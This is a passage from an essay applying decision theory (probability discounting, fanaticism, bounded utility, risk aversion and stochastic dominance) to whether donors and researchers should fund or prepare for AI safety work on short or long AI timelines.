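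Another objection is that, even if the risks are real, the future is too small to favour reducing them once people ignore remote possibilities such as space settlement and digital minds. Kosonen tests this by comparing gifts of $10,000. A gift to a malaria charity saves about 2.5 lives, while a gift to AI safety, on her cautious assumptions, cuts the risk of catastrophe by one in ten billion. The gift to AI safety does better if the expected number of people in the far future, which she counts from a hundred years on, is more than 25 billion. With a population of 11 billion and lives of 80 years, that takes an expected 182 years beyond the first hundred. If the risk of extinction is the same every year, humanity needs a total expected lifespan of 265 years, which means a yearly risk below 0.38%. Ord's estimate of one in six over a century comes to 0.18% a year. Other causes depend much more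 on a long future. On the same assumptions, humanity would have to last 900,000 years for pandemic prevention to beat the malaria charity, and 600 million years for asteroid detection to do so.

The remaining argument is that any one person is so unlikely to affect whether a catastrophe happens that they should ignore the possibility. In the interview, Kosonen calls this the strongest argument. A $10,000 gift's one-in-ten-billion chance of making a difference is below most of the proposed thresholds, and someone who ignores unlikely states would give the money to the malaria charity. Kosonen replies by pointing to the faults already described in the state-based versions, and to what happens when everybody follows the rule.

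She imagines an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Many defence systems could fire at it, each at a small cost and with a tiny chance of success. Suppose there are a million systems and each has a five-in-a-million chance. If all of them fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. But an operator who uses Daniel Bernoulli's threshold ignores a five-in-a-million chance, sees only the cost, and does nothing. If all the operators reason this way, the asteroid hits. They all want the same thing and follow the same theory correctly, but they bring about a result that the theory itself ranks as far worse than if they had all fired.

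To avoid this, Kosonen says, discounters would have to ask whether everyone's efforts together have a non-negligible chance of making a difference. They could lower the threshold until such cases stop arising, or add up the chances that different people face and refuse to discount when the total is high enough. Monton and Smith already propose something similar for one person's repeated choices over time, which would deal with the case of crossing roads. The collective test would still let the mugger's victims discount his claim, because their chances all depend on it.

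Kosonen estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would cut the probability of an AI catastrophe in the next century by at least one in 100,000. She assumes that the risk is at least 0.1% and that the money would remove at least a hundredth of it. The resulting figure is high enough for her argument under Condorcet's threshold and only just high enough under Daniel Bernoulli's, but it is a tenth of what Buffon's requires. She calls the estimate conservative, though, and it rises to one in 2,000 with the 5% risk that AI researchers gave in a survey she cites. The invented field in the earlier example, which achieves a 1% chance with $3 billion, is more than 300 times as effective per dollar as her lower bound.

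The collective figure can also be divided by timeline, since it covers every arrival date in the next hundred years. If short timelines account for a fifth of it, the billion dollars has a one-in-500,000 chance of averting a catastrophe on those timelines, which is above Lewis's and Monton's figures but below the rest. A critic could reply that the relevant collective is everyone who works on AI risk on any timeline, and a supporter could extend it to everyone who works to prevent any catastrophe. Kosonen acknowledges that the test needs an account of who counts, and that it makes a person's duty depend on how many strangers, perhaps very distant ones, face similar choices.

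### Whether an individual can count the collective's chance

A person choosing a career does not control what the other 4,999 people do. They can only choose whether to join the field, which changes the probability by two in a million. The field's 1% is the difference between everyone working on the problem and nobody doing so, and no individual can make that choice. Utilitarians, who judge an action by its results, may therefore see no reason for the 1% to affect their decision.

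Kosonen surveys several ways to justify counting the small chance. Under evidential decision theory, people should judge an act by what they would expect to happen given that they chose it. If similar people tend to choose alike, one person's decision to ignore the small chance is evidence that many others will ignore it too. She accepts that this justification fails where the evidence is weak, and a researcher's choice between two jobs is probably weak evidence of what thousands of other people will do. Rule-consequentialists ask which rule has the best results if people generally accept it, and a rule of contributing to efforts like asteroid defence does well. Some other philosophers argue that groups have reasons of their own, which give their members reasons to do their part. Others argue that people can help to bring about a result without making the difference to it, so long as it is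 still open whether enough others will contribute.

All of these require a further theory, which the leverage argument itself does not use. But someone can use the collective's chance only to decide whether a possibility is worth considering, and then compare jobs by their own effect. The field's 1% chance would then allow its members to count their own two-in-a-million chance, and the comparison between short and long timelines would proceed as before. In the earlier example, the field cuts risk by five percentage points whether AI comes early or late. Multiplying by the probabilities of the two timelines, 20% and 80%, gives the field a 1% chance of averting a catastrophe from early AI and a 4% chance of averting one from later AI. Both are above every proposed threshold.

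Kosonen's case does not depend on the collective test being right. If it is right, discounting small probabilities does not rule out work on AI risk. If it is wrong, she argues, discounting leads groups of well-meaning people into disasters they could have prevented, which is a reason to reject discounting. Someone who finds the test unconvincing can still reject that conclusion by saying that a rational person is not to blame for what a million others do. That position is coherent, but combined with Buffon's threshold it rules out careers in AI safety on long timelines as well as short ones, voting in national elections to change the result, and a pilot's drill before any single flight.

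## Applying decision theories that have no threshold

Someone who rejects probability thresholds still has to decide how much a small chance of a huge payoff is worth. Decision theorists have several answers that keep every probability in the calculation. These answers differ sharply on Pascal's mugging but much less on whether to prepare for early or late AI, because the same future is usually at stake either way.

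### The devil's offers

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on.

| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
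|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 50% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each swap looks like a bargain, since it multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by a tenth of a percent. But a person who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory for comparing risky options has at least one of three unwelcome features:

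- Reckless theories favour giving up any sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one, which is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- Timid theories sometimes allow a person to refuse a slightly smaller chance of a better payoff, however much better it is.
- Non-transitive theories allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Suppose a ticket guarantees a good payoff and can be swapped for one with a slightly lower probability of a much larger payoff, which can be swapped again in the same way. If a large enough payoff always makes up for a slight fall in probability, each swap can be an improvement, and a finite number of swaps can lower the probability to any level above zero. If betterness is also transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. Every theory must therefore accept that conclusion, deny that a large enough payoff always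 makes up for a slight fall in probability, or deny that betterness is transitive.

Timidity seems sensible when the prize is a longer life for oneself. Francis, in *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, finds it much harder to accept when each ticket would save ten times as many people as the one before. Every swap then raises the expected number of people saved almost tenfold, but a timid rescuer must still refuse one of them.

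Timidity also makes the right choice depend on events that nobody here can affect. Suppose a rescuer can choose between a 99% chance of saving a million people and a 0.1% chance of saving 1,000. The small rescue would succeed only in cases where the large one would fail. The large rescue is obviously better. Now suppose someone in a distant galaxy, which the rescuer cannot influence, will save 1,000 people there in exactly the cases where the large rescue would succeed. Counting everyone, the choice is now between a 99% chance of saving 1,001,000 people and a 99.1% chance of saving 1,000. In at least one case of this kind, a timid theory has to deny that the large rescue is better.

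Giving up transitivity leads to circular preferences like those of the donor who kept paying to exchange one charity for another. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give it up, although they think their paradox is a fair reason to take that option more seriously.

### When the size of the future cancels

A researcher who chooses whether to prepare for short or long timelines gives up one small chance for another, whereas someone who accepts the devil's offer gives up something certain for a remote chance. As before, *p* is the probability that AI comes soon, and *q*ₛ and *q*ₗ are the researcher's chances of making the difference if it comes soon and if it comes later. Preparing for early AI raises the probability of a good future by *p* × *q*ₛ, and preparing for late AI raises it by (1 − *p*) × *q*ₗ.

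If a good future is worth the same on both timelines, its value cancels, as it did from the leverage ratio, and the project that adds more to the probability of a good future has the higher expected value. Suppose *p* is 20%, *q*ₛ is five in a million and *q*ₗ is one in a million. Preparing for early AI adds 1.0 in a million to that probability, and preparing for late AI adds 0.8 in a million. Preparing for early AI is better whether the future holds eight billion people or 10³⁰. A limit on how much the future can count lowers the value of both projects by the same proportion.

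Most rival theories agree because one option stochastically dominates the other, meaning it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, calls the principle of choosing such options fairly uncontroversial, even among people who reject other parts of standard decision theory. When the only possible outcomes are a good future and a catastrophe, the option that makes the good future more likely always dominates. A fanatic, someone with bounded utility, and someone averse to risks to the world can therefore use the same calculation. The objection that the far future has too much influence on such decisions applies to both kinds of work, so it gives no reason to prefer long timelines.

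Forethought's estimates complicate this slightly because they make success more valuable in 2035 than in 2027. MacAskill and Taylor measure that value by the chance of a near-best future, so a limit on how much such a future counts doesn't change the ratio between the chances for the two years. But if a merely good future were already close to the limit, the date would matter less to the value of success, and the leverage ratio on Taylor's figures would rise from 2.3 back toward 3.

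### Bounded utility when the stakes differ

The value of the future no longer cancels out if one project aims at a much larger future than the other. Suppose preparing for early AI has a three-in-a-million chance of securing a future with 10¹² people, and a long project on space settlement has a one-in-a-million chance of securing one with 10¹⁵. Both chances include the probability of the timeline. In expectation, the first project saves three million lives and the second saves a billion, so someone who counts every life equally chooses the second.

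A person can resist this by putting an upper limit on utility, the number they multiply by probability when they decide. For example, the utility of a future with *N* people might be

*u*(*N*) = *N* / (*N* + 10¹²)

Utility here can approach 1 but never reach it. The smaller future has a utility of 0.5 and the larger one 0.999. Multiplying these by their probabilities, three in a million and one in a million, gives expected utilities of 1.5 millionths and about 1.0 millionths, so the early project now ranks higher. If the early project had aimed at the larger future, the limit on utility would have put it at a disadvantage instead.

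The value of the future also doesn't cancel when the alternative is a modest but certain good. Suppose a career in health aid would certainly save 100 lives, and a career in AI safety has a two-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill everyone. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the safety career saves 16,000 lives in expectation. Health aid would do better only if the limit made preventing the catastrophe count for less than saving 50 million lives, which is under 1% of the people it would kill. A limit that only stops distant generations from dominating the calculation therefore leaves the safety career ahead. Even without a limit, health aid would do better by the same count if the chance of preventing the catastrophe were below about one in 80 million.

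In some cases, bounded utility even favours work to prevent extinction more strongly. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that such work slightly shifts the probability of a catastrophe, and that probability may itself be quite ordinary. A sure benefit mostly adds to worlds that will turn out very well anyway, and if those worlds are already near the upper limit, it adds almost no utility.

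Suppose utility has a limit of 100, a very good future comes close to it, and a catastrophe leaves utility at 50. A career in health aid adds 0.0001 if the catastrophe happens and almost nothing if it doesn't. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, the health career is worth 0.00001 in expectation. A career that lowers that risk by two in a million is worth 0.0001, ten times as much. If the risk were 90%, the two careers would be almost equal. Someone who turns to bounded utility to avoid long shots may therefore have to accept this one, especially if they think humanity will probably survive.

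Bounded utility also has odd results at ordinary probabilities. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, a coin toss gives ten billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second toss gives 10⁸⁰ years on heads, but adds one second to the misery on tails. If the value of ten billion years is close enough to the upper bound on utility, the extra years count for less than the extra second, so a person should choose the first toss. Beckstead and Thomas consider this an implausibly extreme aversion to risk.

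### Accepting fanaticism

Some philosophers accept fanaticism because it follows from principles that seem harmless. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* gives an argument that relies on uncertainty about a distant planet. In a version with small numbers, a person on Earth can create one happy life for certain or take a 10% chance of creating 11. The distant planet will have no happy lives if the gamble would succeed. If the gamble would fail, the planet is equally likely to have any number from one to ten. The table shows the probability of each total number of happy lives across both planets.

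| Total happy lives | If the person chooses the sure life | If the person takes the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

The gamble moves a 1% probability from the worst total to the best, so it stochastically dominates the sure life. If events on the distant planet should not affect the choice, the gamble must also be better on its own. The same construction works for a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,001 lives, as long as the number on the distant planet can be anything up to a million. A large enough payoff makes the gamble better, however small the probability.

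Hayden Wilkinson makes a related argument about the past, which Russell examines. Archaeologists know little about how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley. If this uncertainty is wide enough, and independent of the gamble, it can make a long shot today stochastically dominate a sure good. Someone who rejects fanaticism then has to choose the long shot while uncertain. But if research settled how well people lived there, they would no longer think the long shot better, whatever the research found. They can work this out before the research is done, so Wilkinson finds it absurd for the uncertainty to affect their choice, and less absurd to accept fanaticism.

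Russell shows that the premises of this argument contradict one another. One premise is stochastic dominance, and another is that an option is not better now if there is some question whose answer, whatever it was, would leave the option no better. Suppose two separate St. Petersburg games produce happy lives, and the second produces one more life than the first at every length. The second game is better by stochastic dominance. But fanatics value the first game, before anyone plays it, above any number of lives the second could produce. They would therefore prefer the first game once they learned the second's result, whatever it was, so the other premise implies that the second game is not better before either is played.

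Keeping stochastic dominance can cost a fanatic money. In Kosonen's example, the fanatic holds the better of two games and knows that, after seeing its result, they would pay $100 to swap that result for the other game. So they pay $50 in advance to make the swap impossible, although they could have kept the better game for free by declining every offer.

Weaker premises avoid this contradiction. Russell shows that the rule about future information, limited to questions with finitely many possible answers, supports fanaticism about either good or bad outcomes, given several other assumptions. But he finds it hard to say why the rule should hold for these questions and fail for those with infinitely many possible answers. He does not know whether fanaticism is true, and thinks every consistent position is strange.

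A person also cannot always choose a sure benefit over a small change in probability without risking ending up worse off in every case. Tarsney proves this with a series of trades. Suppose a person has 1,001 benefits in each of 1,000 equally likely cases. Each trade adds one benefit in every case but removes 1,001 from a different one of them. If the person always prefers a sure benefit to avoiding a one-in-1,000 chance of a large loss, they regard every trade as an improvement. Yet after 1,000 trades they have 1,000 benefits in each case, one fewer than they started with. Tarsney suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should treat some options as incomparable, so that a person may choose either but must stay consistent with earlier choices.

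Accepting fanaticism doesn't give anyone a special reason to prepare for early AI. A fanatic who assigns a 20% chance to AI coming soon and uses a leverage ratio of 3 still gives short timelines 43% of the weight. Fanatics differ from other people in cases like the world with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and leverage of 10¹², and even then they need a reason besides the size of the future to believe the leverage figure.

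Infinite payoffs could upset this comparison. Beckstead and Thomas argue that fanatics must value any chance of an infinite payoff above every finite good, which could make the choice depend on tiny differences in the probability of eternal life. They also mention the view that flourishing descendants are probably best placed to achieve an infinite payoff, if one is possible at all. A fanatic who accepts this can still ask which work does more for humanity's survival and flourishing.

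The same paper argues that someone who is unsure which theory is right may still end up fanatical. If they treat uncertainty about theories like any other uncertainty and maximise expected utility, even slight confidence in a theory with unbounded utility makes their own utility unbounded. They could avoid this by following the theory they find most plausible. But they don't need to choose between theories when both kinds of work aim to secure the same future.

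### Risk aversion about making a difference

Some people care more about having made the world better than about how well it goes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI comes soon, and that preparing for early AI makes a difference of 5 units if it does, while preparing for late AI makes a difference of 1 unit if AI comes later. Each project does nothing on the other timeline. Preparing for early AI has the higher expected value, at 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 units, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 units for preparing for late AI.

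A person who dislikes the 80% chance of achieving nothing may disagree. In risk-weighted expected utility theory, a leading account of risk aversion that Beckstead and Thomas describe, a payoff *y* with probability *p* is worth

*r*(*p*) × *u*(*y*)

where *u* is utility and *r* expresses the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*² and utility equals the size of the difference, preparing for early AI is worth 0.2² × 5 = 0.20 and preparing for late AI is worth 0.8² × 1 = 0.64. The person prefers long timelines, although nothing in the example is improbable enough to be Pascalian.

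Squaring the probabilities squares the break-even leverage ratio. At a probability of 20%, early AI needs a ratio of more than 16 instead of 4. At 10% it needs 81 instead of 9, and at 1% it needs 9,801 instead of 99. On this view, none of the published ratios justifies a focus on short timelines at these probabilities.

However, this result depends on higher leverage meaning a larger difference. Higher leverage could also mean a higher chance of making the same difference, as in the example where *q*ₛ was five in a million and *q*ₗ was one in a million. The overall chance was 1.0 in a million for early AI and 0.8 in a million for late AI, and squaring two positive numbers doesn't change which is larger. Someone who wants to save the same future on either timeline should therefore still prepare for early AI, however strongly they dislike failing to make a difference.

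Risk aversion of this kind has a much larger effect on the choice between AI safety and health aid. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Hilary Greaves says that people who want to be sure of making a difference should avoid work on extinction risk, because one person's contribution is so unlikely to change the outcome. The square rule gives a two-in-a-million chance a weight of four in a trillion, so health aid that certainly saves 100 lives does better unless averting the catastrophe would save more than 25 trillion lives. Greaves adds that this is not what risk aversion normally means.

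In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2022) argue that this attitude conflicts with benevolence because it can lead people to choose stochastically dominated options. A coin toss illustrates this, with numbers representing the total value of the world.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Safe project | 11 | 1 |
| Risky project | 2 | 12 |

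The risky project gives an even chance of 2 or 12, while the safe one gives an even chance of 1 or 11. Anyone who wants the world to go well should choose the risky project. But the risky project makes a difference of −8 on heads and +12 on tails, while the safe one makes a difference of +1 either way. Under the square rule, the risky project is worth −8 + 0.25 × 20 = −3 and the safe one is worth 1. Someone who is risk-averse about the difference they make therefore chooses the safe project, which leaves the world with worse prospects.

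Greaves and colleagues also argue that these preferences can defeat a group's shared aims. Suppose 10,000 people can each either do 1 unit of good for certain or take an independent 10% chance of doing 20 units. Under the square rule, the gamble is worth only 0.2 to each of them, so they all choose the sure good and do 10,000 units in total. If they had all gambled, they would almost certainly have done between 18,000 and 22,000.

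This second objection is weaker for timelines because researchers' gambles are not independent. If 5,000 researchers all prepare for early AI, and each achieves 5 units only if it comes soon, the group has a 20% chance of achieving 25,000 units and an 80% chance of achieving nothing. Preparing for late AI would give them an 80% chance of achieving 5,000 units. A group could reasonably dislike the first gamble, and adding more researchers wouldn't make it safer.

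People who want to keep some concern for the difference they make can modify the view. *Better difference-making views* proposes, among other changes, sorting each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them. In the coin example, we compare the worse result of each project with the worse result of doing nothing, and the better result with the better. The risky project then makes a difference of +2 in both comparisons and the safe one +1, so the risky project is better. The modified view no longer depends on whether a particular person's work succeeds on heads or tails, which is much of what concerns someone who wants to make a difference personally.

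### Stochastic dominance with an uncertain background

Stochastic dominance can also settle the choice between preparing for early AI, with a 20% chance of making a difference of 5 units, and preparing for late AI, with an 80% chance of making a difference of 1 unit. Neither option dominates when the two are considered alone, because preparing for late AI is more likely to achieve at least 1 unit and preparing for early AI is more likely to achieve 5. But the world's total value also depends on many things the researcher cannot affect.

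In earlier work that Kosonen summarises, Christian Tarsney proposed stochastic dominance as the only requirement of rational choice under risk. He found that with enough background uncertainty, the option with the higher expected value dominates the other. Suppose the rest of the world's value follows a double exponential distribution, which has a sharp peak and fairly thick tails, and is independent of the timeline and the researcher's success. If its standard deviation is at least about 12 units, preparing for early AI gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given total value as preparing for late AI does. This is a small amount of uncertainty, because a researcher's 5 units are tiny compared with everything else that could happen to the world.

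Long shots require much more uncertainty. With the same distribution, a gamble with a small probability *p* can dominate a sure good only if the standard deviation is at least about 1.4 / *p* times the size of the sure good, however large the prize. For a two-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction to dominate saving 100 lives, the standard deviation must be at least about 70 million lives. Uncertainty about the future of eight billion people could easily be that large. In Bostrom's mugging, the mugger had a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and Pascal valued his wallet at one happy day, so the standard deviation would have to be at least about 14 quadrillion happy days. Pascal could keep his wallet unless he was already that uncertain about the number of happy days to come.

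Tarsney's approach therefore separates AI safety from the mugger without ignoring any probability. This separation depends on the shape of the uncertainty, though. If the uncertainty followed a normal distribution, which has thinner tails, neither option would dominate in these examples, however wide the distribution was. When neither option dominates, a person may choose either. Russell calls this rejection of fanaticism half-hearted because people may still take the fanatical gamble.

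### Risk aversion about how the world goes

A person can dislike risks to the world without caring whether they personally make a difference. This attitude can favour short timelines, because some of the most dangerous worlds are those in which AI comes soon. Suppose the world will be worth 20 units if AI comes soon and 100 if it comes later, with the same 20% and 80% probabilities. The square rule then gives the world a value of

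20 + 0.8² × (100 − 20) = 71.2

Preparing for early AI raises the value of the early-AI outcome from 20 to 25, which raises the result from 71.2 to 73, a gain of 1.8. Preparing for late AI raises the value of the late-AI outcome from 100 to 101, which raises the result to only 71.84, a gain of 0.64.

| How the person decides | Preparing for early AI | Preparing for late AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1.0 | 0.8 |
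| Square rule applied to the difference they make | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Square rule applied to the value of the world | 1.8 | 0.64 |

Risk aversion therefore favours working on long timelines for someone who fears wasting their career, but on short timelines for someone who fears the worst futures. For the second person, the break-even leverage ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8 if short timelines have a 20% probability. At 1% it falls from 99 to about 49, so the careful sceptic with a leverage ratio of 3 still has good reason to focus on later AI.

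The direction also depends on which timeline leads to the worse world. If late AI did, because it gave authoritarian governments time to gain control, the square rule would favour preparing for late AI by 0.96 to 0.20. If both timelines had the same two possible outcomes, one catastrophic and one good, the person's attitude to risk would again make no difference, and they should choose the work that makes the good outcome more likely.
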